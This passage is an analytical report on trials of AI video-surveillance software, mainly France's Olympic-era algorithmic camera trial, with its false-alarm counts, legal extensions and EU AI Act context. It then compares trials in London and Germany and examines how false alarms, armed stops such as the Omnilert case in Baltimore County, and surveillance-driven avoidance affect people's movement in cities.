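The worst result came from the Cannes film festival in May 2024, where there were 37,194 alerts in 12 days, or about two a minute around the clock. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them and never got to the other 11,555. If a real emergency had been among the alerts, there was roughly a 31% chance that nobody would have looked at it.

None of the 25,639 alerts required a response from an officer on the ground. If the alerts had been independent, this would suggest that fewer than about one in 8,500 required one. Only the rules for closed areas and direction of movement worked, and the people they detected in closed areas were the festival's own security guards.

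Cannes was also the only user to test weapon detection. Wintics had decided not to offer it because its software wasn't good enough. At the festival, the Videtics program raised alerts for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and missed some of the guns police officers carried close to their bodies.

The tests went better at later events. For the Christmas market, the city chose cameras mounted lower, raised the alert threshold and spent longer preparing with the supplier. The software then detected toy guns and the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. One alert led municipal police to the funfair, where they found a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall. It was the only alert in the Cannes tests that officers went to check in person.

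Some failures had little to do with image recognition. During the Cannes marathon, the rule for direction of movement was set the wrong way round, and the supplier fixed it only after the race. At the NRJ Music Awards, poor coordination with the organisers left the detection zones in the wrong places. The law also allowed only municipal police officers to use the software in Cannes, so the civilian camera operators, who knew the cameras best, couldn't use it. The police, meanwhile, wanted their officers on the street during big events.

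### Where the software worked

The French software worked best where the rule was simple and the place was usually empty. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic rowing and canoeing venue, the Paris police used it to watch a large uninhabited area that they couldn't patrol constantly. Officers on bicycles could reach most of it quickly, and a drone could check an alert before they set off. Branches in the wind, animals and insects still caused many false alarms, but the committee saw a clear benefit for the police only at this site.

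SNCF used the software in a similar way. It left out stations near the Stade de France because they already had plenty of staff. It also left out stations where nobody could arrive in time, since an alert about someone crossing the tracks is useless if the nearest guard is several minutes away. The best candidates were stations such as Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, which had guards but too few to cover every area.

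The software detected fires and fallen people so poorly that users tested these functions very little. The fire detectors reacted to headlights, emergency lights, shop signs and the reflection of a low sun. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a person lying on the ground. Errors in detecting abandoned objects included mistaking people sitting still, some of them homeless, for luggage.

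The setting mattered as much as the type of event. Results were better in indoor corridors than in open squares. Technicians had adjusted many cameras in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics, some became so unreliable that staff temporarily switched them off. Detection was also much weaker at night, even with infrared cameras, which is a problem for the railways because most people who walk onto the tracks do so at night.

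### Crowd movement was almost untested

Of the eight events in the decree, a sudden crowd movement is the most likely to indicate an attack in progress, but the trial produced almost no evidence of how well the software detects such movements.

RATP set the required speed so high that it received no such alert during the Olympics; its only one came earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF recorded two in the entire trial, the Paris police recorded two during the Paralympics, and Cannes recorded none at its festival. The published counts total five alerts, and at least one of SNCF's seems to have been false. The software had difficulty distinguishing people who were fleeing from a group walking in the same direction.

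The Paris police nevertheless list crowd movement among the uses that performed well. Both of their alerts were correct, but two alerts are very little evidence, and nobody checked how many movements the software had missed. RATP, which set a high threshold, had no false alarms for crowd movement during the Games, but a system that never issued an alert would also have had none.

Density detection had a milder version of the same problem. Its threshold of five people per square metre was high enough that Cannes received no density alerts during its festival. SNCF received five during the Olympics. All were correct, but with so few alerts, the 95% lower bound on precision is 55%. The Paris police and RATP received hundreds, with a precision close to 90%, so density detection has better support. The alerts were less useful than this precision suggests, because crowds tend to form at station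 entrances and stadium exits, where staff are already present.

### Interventions, and the question of terrorism

Dumont and de La Gontrie counted eight interventions on the ground that followed an alert: seven by SNCF and one by the Paris police. Most involved people in closed areas. One, at the Gare du Nord during the Paralympics, involved an abandoned object, and SNCF put up a cordon and sent a dog team. RATP passed 62 alerts to its control room over the whole trial and sent out a team for a few of them. The budget comes to more than €110,000 for each of the eight counted interventions, although including RATP's would lower the average.

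The committee considers this number extremely low for the money and equipment involved. It also argues that interventions are too narrow a measure, because an operator who checks an alert and finds nothing wrong has still done something useful. This is partly right, since checking a suitcase on screen can save sending someone to look at it. But it saves effort only if staff would have had to deal with the suitcase anyway. If the software mistakes a puddle for a bag, checking the alert just adds work.

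RATP also reported that its teams arrived in half the time after an alert. This could be the most valuable result of the trial, because dispatch and travel take up much of any response. Without the actual times or the kinds of incident RATP compared, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the extra staff on duty for the Games.

None of the interventions in the committee's account concerned terrorism, but there was no attack at these events for the software to detect. The closest case to an armed attacker involved the katana from the funfair. The object at the Gare du Nord was like the 14,000 or so for which SNCF sets up a cordon every year.

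France's counter-terrorism prosecutor, Olivier Christen, said in September 2024 that the authorities had foiled three plots connected with the Games. In one case, police arrested an 18-year-old on suspicion of planning an attack around the football stadium in Saint-Étienne. The arrest came in May, two months before the first Olympic match there. On the night before the opening ceremony, saboteurs damaged several high-speed railway lines, according to an Assemblée nationale study of security for the 2030 Winter Games. They struck trackside equipment in the countryside, far from the stations in SNCF's trial.

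### What the users and the Senate concluded

Almost all the RATP and SNCF staff the committee met wanted to keep the software. In an internal poll at SNCF, five of six camera operators wanted the trial to continue. One told the committee that the false alarms didn't bother him because he could always see what had caused them. The Paris police were more divided, and one officer said the software was perhaps the future but not the present. Staff in Cannes were unconvinced after the festival but satisfied after the Christmas market.

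These opinions are good evidence that people can work with the software when it raises a few dozen alerts a day, but weaker evidence that it makes anyone safer, since the operators had rarely seen it lead to an intervention. Some of their complaints also show that it was far from saving labour. Paris officers asked for a sound with each alert so that nobody would have to keep watching the alert screen. They also had to record every alert by hand in a spreadsheet, which took one officer's full time.

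The staff asked for software that could detect fights and vandalism, find street vendors, and search for or follow a particular person, which had little to do with terrorism. The Paris police thought the software might be more useful in everyday policing than at exceptional events.

The trial's design made it hard to tell what the software adds. The law allowed the software only at events with a serious security risk, where the authorities deploy the most people. At one Olympic stadium, the police pointed a camera at a side door that officers were already guarding. A trial on ordinary weekdays, with the software on for some weeks and off for others, would have given a better idea of its effect.

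Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial, possibly beyond sporting and cultural events, with more freedom for users to adjust the settings. This is a reasonable overall verdict, but the results differed widely across the eight types of event the software was meant to detect. The figures support further use on railway tracks and in other closed areas, but they also justify dropping the fire and fall detectors in the form that France tested. The trial did little to settle whether the software can detect crowd movement or weapons.

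The two senators also reported that CNIL, the data protection authority, had carried out nine inspections and found that users generally kept to the events named in the law. The main breach of procedure was that the Paris police published the order authorising the software for the Olympics five days after they had started using it.

### The law after the Olympics

Legal authority for the trial expired on 31 March 2025. Lawmakers had tried to extend it through an amendment to a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck down the amendment on 24 April. The Council found no link, even an indirect one, between the amendment and the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, so it didn't settle whether a longer trial would be constitutional.

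The government tried again to renew the trial with Article 35 of its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. In a committee debate at the Assemblée nationale, a member who had studied the bill argued for starting preparations early, because the organisers of the Paris Games had run out of time to get the software working. Parliament passed the law on 20 March 2026, renewing the trial until the end of 2027. The authorisation to use the software under the 2023 law had expired almost a year earlier.

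Four months later, lawmakers changed the rules again through RIPOST, a wide-ranging law on public order. The table compares the 2023 law with the text that the French Senate adopted on 21 July 2026.

| | 2023 law | RIPOST, as adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the trial | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Events | Sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk | The same, plus other events at particular risk |
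| Other places | Surroundings of the event and transport serving it | Also buildings and public places at particular risk, permanently or in exceptional circumstances |
| Length of a permit for events | One month, renewable | One month, renewable |
| Length of a permit for other places | – | Three months, renewable, in exceptional circumstances; as long as the camera permit if the risk is permanent |

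The stated purpose is still to prevent terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. The interior minister decides which buildings and places qualify, and the ministry had not published the list by early September. La Quadrature du Net points out that officials have already interpreted these risks broadly, applying them to Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and football matches.

The Constitutional Council ruled on the law on 14 August 2026, in decision 2026-915 DC. It upheld most of the text and struck down several parts, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) reported when the law took effect that the main measures had been upheld, including the extension to 2030.

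It is less clear how long a permit can last at a place with a permanent risk. The July text applies the three-month limit only to exceptional circumstances, while La Quadrature's summary of the final law makes no such distinction. French camera permits normally last five years, so under the July text a single decision could cover a railway station for the rest of the trial. If La Quadrature's summary is right, the authorities would have to justify the software again every three months.

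The wider scope could at least produce better evidence, because software that runs for months in the same station with ordinary staffing would avoid two weaknesses of the Olympic trial. But somebody would have to measure the results, and La Quadrature asked in September whether the state would reappoint the evaluation committee.

### The EU AI Act

European law regulates these systems according to what they infer about people, and those that infer less about intentions are likely to face fewer obligations. The AI Act of 2024 bans the police from using live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions that include a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. It also bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Software that counts a crowd or detects a suitcase falls outside both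 bans and doesn't obviously fit any of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Software that detects hostile intent might well fit one, because the Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk and defines it to include inferring people's intentions from biometric data, which can include the way they move. Its maker would then have to manage risks, document accuracy and provide for human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

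### Trials in London and Germany

Transport for London tested a more ambitious system at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. The system used eleven algorithms to detect people on the tracks, fare evasion, weapons and aggressive behaviour, among other things. It issued more than 44,000 alerts, about 120 a day, and staff received 19,000 of them in real time, according to documents that the magazine *WIRED* obtained and reported on in February 2024.

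The trial focused on safety and ordinary crime. The software wrongly flagged children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare dodgers, and it couldn't tell folding bicycles from other ones. The developers had too little footage of aggression to train a detector, so they used raised arms as a substitute. To help the system recognise weapons, a police officer showed a machete and a gun to the cameras while the station was closed. This footage could help train the software, but it doesn't show how often the software would detect a weapon in a crowd.

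Transport for London blurred faces at first, but during the trial it stopped doing so for people suspected of not paying their fares. A system that may be able to detect knives will be used nearly all the time to detect fare evasion, because fare evasion happens every day.

German police have concentrated on street violence. Mannheim began its trial in December 2018 with the Fraunhofer IOSB research institute, which develops the software. Like other pose detectors, the software reduces people to stick figures, and it looks for movements such as punches and kicks. Hugs have caused false alarms because they can look much like grappling. The project was to last about five years, but the partners extended it because the software wasn't ready.

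Hamburg tried the same institute's software on four of the cameras at the Hansaplatz, a square near the main station, for three months from July 2023. The city started another trial in September 2025, after changing its law to let developers train the software on real footage from the cameras. Training on local footage should help, but it also means that a good result on the Hansaplatz would be weak evidence of how well the software works on other squares.

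Berlin amended its police law in December 2025 to allow behaviour-recognition software in places with a lot of crime. One of the city's sites for 2026 is Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction in Kreuzberg known for drug dealing and violence. As in Mannheim and Hamburg, the case for the software is based on crimes that happen there every week. The police should therefore be able to measure its recall by comparing its alerts with the fights that officers, witnesses and hospitals report.

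Crowd-safety predictions can also be checked often. A project like the one in Greater Manchester could compare predicted densities with a count at every home match at a football ground such as Old Trafford. Stewards could learn within a season whether the warnings came early enough for them to open a gate.

These trials differ from the French one in who judged the results. Transport for London assessed its own system, and the German police forces worked with the institute that was developing theirs. Organisations in this position know the software well but have reasons to want it to succeed. The French committee was only partly independent of the users, yet it published unfavourable figures, including the 11,555 alerts in Cannes that nobody had time to handle.

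## How false alarms affect people's movement in cities

Most false alarms in the French trial appeared only on an operator's screen and changed nobody's route. A false alarm affects movement when people in the street act on it, or when people expect that someone might. A crowd may run from an attack that isn't happening, and police may stop somebody who has done nothing. Staff may repeatedly disturb people who sit or stand in one place, and others may avoid a place because it has camera surveillance. Researchers have documented crowd flight best, although AI played no part in the cases they studied. Avoidance is the hardest to measure, and much of the evidence is what people say they would do.

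### Crowds that flee a false alarm

On 24 November 2017, hundreds of people fled along Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, because they believed a terrorist attack had begun. Armed police told people to hide or leave, and shops, restaurants and stations closed while officers looked for an attacker. The police stood down after 90 minutes. A noisy quarrel between two men at Oxford Circus underground station seems to have caused the alarm. The ambulance service treated 16 people, nine of whom went to hospital.

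Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022), in *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, searched a database of news reports for similar incidents. They found 126 false alarms in ten years, but people ran in only 26 of them. The table groups the causes they list for those 26.

| What people fled from | Incidents | Injuries from the flight |
|---|---:|---:|
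| A fight, an argument or an arrest | 8 | 17 |
| A bang, breaking glass or a small explosion | 7 | 1 |
| A fire or overheating equipment | 4 | 1 |
| An unknown gas | 2 | 0 |
| Something else | 5 | 0 |

Oxford Street accounts for 16 of the 19 injuries caused by running. The original fights, crashes and fumes injured 47 people, more than twice as many. In almost every case, people had misread something they saw, heard or smelt. But the last row includes a false fire alarm at Liverpool Street station in 2015, so a mistaken warning from a building's alarm can also make people run.

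Barr and colleagues reject the idea that these crowds were in a "mass panic". They examined 124 video clips and found that while some people ran, others walked away, filmed or went to see what was happening. Pushing and trampling appeared in fewer than half of the 26 incidents, and more often in the written reports than in the videos. This may be because newspapers exaggerated, or because people started filming only after the worst moment. Official British advice tells people to run from an attack, so someone who runs from an unexplained bang may be acting sensibly on poor information.

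People can still die when a crowd flees a false alarm, especially in a packed square. On 3 June 2017, tens of thousands of football fans were watching the Champions League final on a big screen in Piazza San Carlo in Turin when a gang used pepper spray to rob people. The crowd mistook the disturbance for an attack and ran. More than 1,500 people were injured, many by broken glass, and at least two women later died of their injuries. Most of the British incidents happened in stations and shopping centres, where people may have found it easier to spread out.

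Recent attacks seem to make people more likely to flee during a false alarm. Ten of the 26 British cases happened in 2017, one of them in a Manchester shopping centre the day after the Arena bombing. False alarms also rose after the Islamist attacks in Europe in 2015, but not after a far-right extremist killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Barr and colleagues suggest that people react more to attacks that seem aimed at people like themselves. But their data come from the news, and editors may be more likely to report a false alarm when terrorism is a big story.

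### What an automated warning might change

According to British guidance on recognising an attack, the first sign is often a crowd moving in the same direction. Crowd-movement software relies on much the same sign, so during the false alarm on Oxford Street, an operator who checked its alert would have seen people running and taken that as confirmation.

Even an alert that is not announced to the public could make people flee if it brings armed officers running into a square. *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats*, a guide for practitioners and policymakers, lists urgent behaviour by the emergency services among the things that make people think an attack is under way.

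French law lets the software alert only its operators. A city that connected it directly to loudspeakers or phones would lose the operators' check, which stops most false alarms. The hypothetical city with 1,000 cameras had 5,256 false alarms a year. If each one triggered a public warning, and one warning in 1,000 made a crowd run, crowds there would flee about five times a year, twice the average that Barr and colleagues found for the whole of Britain.

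People might also get used to the warnings. Northern Ireland had 363 hoax bomb alerts in 2010 alone, yet the review, which covered ten years, found only one false alarm there of the kind it studied. Barr and colleagues suggest that people may have become habituated, or that newspapers no longer found such incidents worth reporting. Habituation would stop some people from fleeing needlessly, but it would also make people slower to leave when a warning was real.

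Cameras might be more useful for ending a false alarm than for announcing an attack. If operators could trace the crowd's movement on Oxford Street back to its source within a few minutes and find only a quarrel, they could say so over the loudspeakers. That announcement would take courage, because telling people to stay near a real attacker would be far worse than letting them flee a false alarm.

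### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

The best-documented wrong stop involves a gun detector called Omnilert, which analyses video from existing cameras in the schools of Baltimore County, Maryland. On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

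- 7:04 pm: Omnilert issued an alert about a possible gun.
- 7:05 to 7:06 pm: Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 pm: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police station because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 pm: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

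The students sued the company, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. Their complaint says that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). One of the students, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating crisps, and the officers found no weapon.

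According to most accounts, the software mistook the crisp packet for a gun. The Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education instead attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. A company spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the packet, among other problems with the image. If the hand was the problem, adding pictures of crisp packets to the training data wouldn't help much.

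*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports a lawsuit's claim that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. That figure is hard to reconcile with the system's record, unless most of its alerts had much lower scores. The inspector general found that the company's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they passed to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Together, that is fewer than one flagged object in 2,500. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were recognition errors.

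The company's reviewers had let this alert through, but the officials who checked it next correctly cancelled it within two minutes. The police still responded because other people had the original alert. The principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the image, and the inspector general found that anyone doing this on a phone could overlook the cancellation. Fifteen people in the school system and the police received the notification. If each independently had a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, so sending an alert to more people can undo the benefit of checking it.

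The message also became more alarming as people passed it on. Three officials had already ruled out the possible gun, but the officers were told that a person had a weapon. *Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active and tell officers when a call began with AI. Both would be easy to do, and either might have led to a calmer approach.

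All four students are Black. The Banner reported that the inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race or gender. But a detector that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with darker skin or in certain lighting, so comparing its false-alarm rates for different groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which testing the software couldn't answer.

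A month after the police stopped him, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it had happened, his grandfather said. This is one person's experience, and there is no reliable estimate of how often alerts lead to armed stops. Raising the alert threshold would reduce such stops but risk missing more guns. A student injured in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the attacker's handgun.

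### People who stay in one place

In the French trial, the software sometimes mistook people sitting still, notably homeless people, for abandoned objects. The Comité d'évaluation considered this more serious than mistaking a bench for luggage.

The software SNCF used during the Olympics probably did not often mistake people for abandoned objects. People could have caused at most 39 of its 168 false alarms for such objects, since furniture, puddles and light caused the rest. An operator who sees a person on the screen can dismiss the alert, and it is unclear whether staff ever woke or moved anyone because of one.

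Better image recognition should reduce this error, but it wouldn't help with a rule that treats lingering as suspicious. Someone who sleeps in a station is lingering, so the alert would be correct under that rule, and more accurate software would flag that person more reliably. The French list of eight events contains no such rule, although researchers count loitering among the anomalies that software should find.

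False alarms would affect some people more than others even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Consider a hypothetical detector that wrongly flags each person once in every 100,000 minutes on camera. A commuter who spends ten minutes a day in a station would set off a false alarm about once every 27 years. A homeless person who spends ten hours a day there would set off about two a year, 60 times as many. If the detector flagged only people who stayed for more than half an hour, the commuter would almost never set it off.

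Homeless people would face more of the alerts, and so would teenagers, who meet in public places because it costs nothing; older people, who stop to rest; and street vendors, who have to stay where customers can find them. A commuter who dislikes being questioned can use another entrance, but someone who depends on the station for warmth may have nowhere comparable to go.

France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority that deals with discrimination, warned the committee that software might mistake disabled people's equipment for forbidden objects. It also warned that the authorities might use the software to find groups standing around in working-class districts. It accepted that the short list of permitted events helps prevent this.

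The Comité d'évaluation found no discriminatory use. The operators had chosen stations because of nearby events or busy interchanges, and RATP said that people of every kind set off its alerts, starting with its own staff. This is reasonable evidence against deliberate targeting during the trial, but much weaker evidence that false alarms affected all groups equally. The only way to establish that is to review the false alarms and record who was in the picture.

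### Staying away

Surveillance might keep people away from a protest or a station even if it never flags them. Lawyers call this a chilling effect when it discourages people from exercising a right.

The London Policing Ethics Panel published a survey of Londoners in 2019 about live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where the police used it, though about half of all respondents thought it would make them feel safer. Crowd-analysis software usually doesn't identify anyone, so it might deter fewer people, provided they knew the difference. Some people who say they would stay away may also still attend.

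For *Mapping Muslims* (2013), civil rights groups interviewed 57 American Muslims about surveillance by the New York police, and some recalled avoiding mosques or student groups. These accounts make it believable that surveillance leads people to avoid some places, but they can't show how common this was. They also concern informers and undercover officers, whom people may fear more than crowd-counting cameras.

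Studies of larger groups have found changes in behaviour, though seldom in the street. Brayne's *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014) found that Americans who had been in contact with the police or courts were less likely to use hospitals, banks and other institutions that keep formal records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or volunteer groups, which suggests that they were specifically avoiding records. Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell abruptly after the 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance. However, reading something else takes very little effort, whereas avoiding a main station could lengthen every journey to work.

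The closest evidence on protests comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study measured events rather than intentions, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey. But protests may have become rarer because police identified and detained the organisers, rather than because others were afraid to come. The result may also apply less well to countries where protesting is less dangerous.

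Some people may go out more if cameras reassure them, but the evidence for reassurance is mixed. Gill and Spriggs's *Assessing the Impact of CCTV* (2005) found that people who knew about local cameras worried about crime more often than people who didn't. The cameras may have reminded them of crime, or worried people may have been more likely to notice cameras.

SNCF told the French Comité d'évaluation that the software improved passengers' sense of safety and didn't restrict their movement. The committee could not show that the trial had deterred anyone from travelling and found no sign that it had encouraged anyone to travel. A survey by the polling company Verian suggested that learning about the software had not affected the journeys of the great majority of users.

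This finding of no effect is useful but limited. The committee also concluded that the operators had informed the public poorly, and people can't avoid software they haven't heard of. Only 11 people asked SNCF about their personal data, three asked RATP and nobody asked the city of Cannes. Many passengers also had no practical alternative to their usual station, so an unchanged journey doesn't prove they were comfortable with the cameras.

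No study seems to have measured whether alerts from crowd-analysis software change pedestrians' routes. A city could test this by switching the alerts on in randomly chosen weeks and counting people at the monitored entrance and in the surrounding streets. The software could do the counting, since it can measure crowd flow. Signs about the cameras would have to stay the same throughout, so that the effect of knowing about the cameras is not confused with the effect of the alerts and the staff who respond to them.

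Such a test would have to be long. Suppose 20,000 people a day use an entrance, this number typically varies by 1,000 from day to day, and the alerts drive away 1% of them, or 200 people. The city would need roughly 200 days with the alerts on and 200 with them off to distinguish that loss from chance. Most of the French deployments lasted two or three days, so even careful counts would have missed an effect of this size.

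### When avoidance becomes the new normal

If false alarms change where people go and developers then retrain an anomaly detector on newer footage, the changed behaviour becomes the baseline with which the detector compares everyone else's movements.

Suppose a detector flags any behaviour seen in fewer than 3% of the people crossing a square. At first, 4% sit on the steps of a fountain, so the detector does not flag them. A few false alarms about bags then bring officers to the steps, and half the people who used to sit there go elsewhere. When the detector is retrained on new footage, only 2% of people sit on the steps, so it flags everyone who still does, although neither their behaviour nor the threshold has changed. More officers come, more people leave, and the percentage falls again.

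The number of alerts in a square might eventually fall because hardly anyone sits there any more. City officials could conclude that the system had made the square more orderly, when it had only moved people to another street. Predictive policing can reinforce itself in a similar way.

The loop is plausible, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it with pedestrians in a real city. The French software couldn't have produced it during the trial, because it didn't learn from the footage it analysed. Retraining on false alarms that people have reviewed, as in the *ALFred* simulation, could counteract the loop, but only if the reviewers accept that sitting on the steps is normal. They may be less likely to accept this once the steps are usually empty.

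A system that warns whenever a place is much busier than its recent average can drift in a similar way. After people have avoided a square for months, an ordinary Saturday crowd could trigger a warning. A fixed limit, such as five people per square metre, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on earlier crowd sizes.
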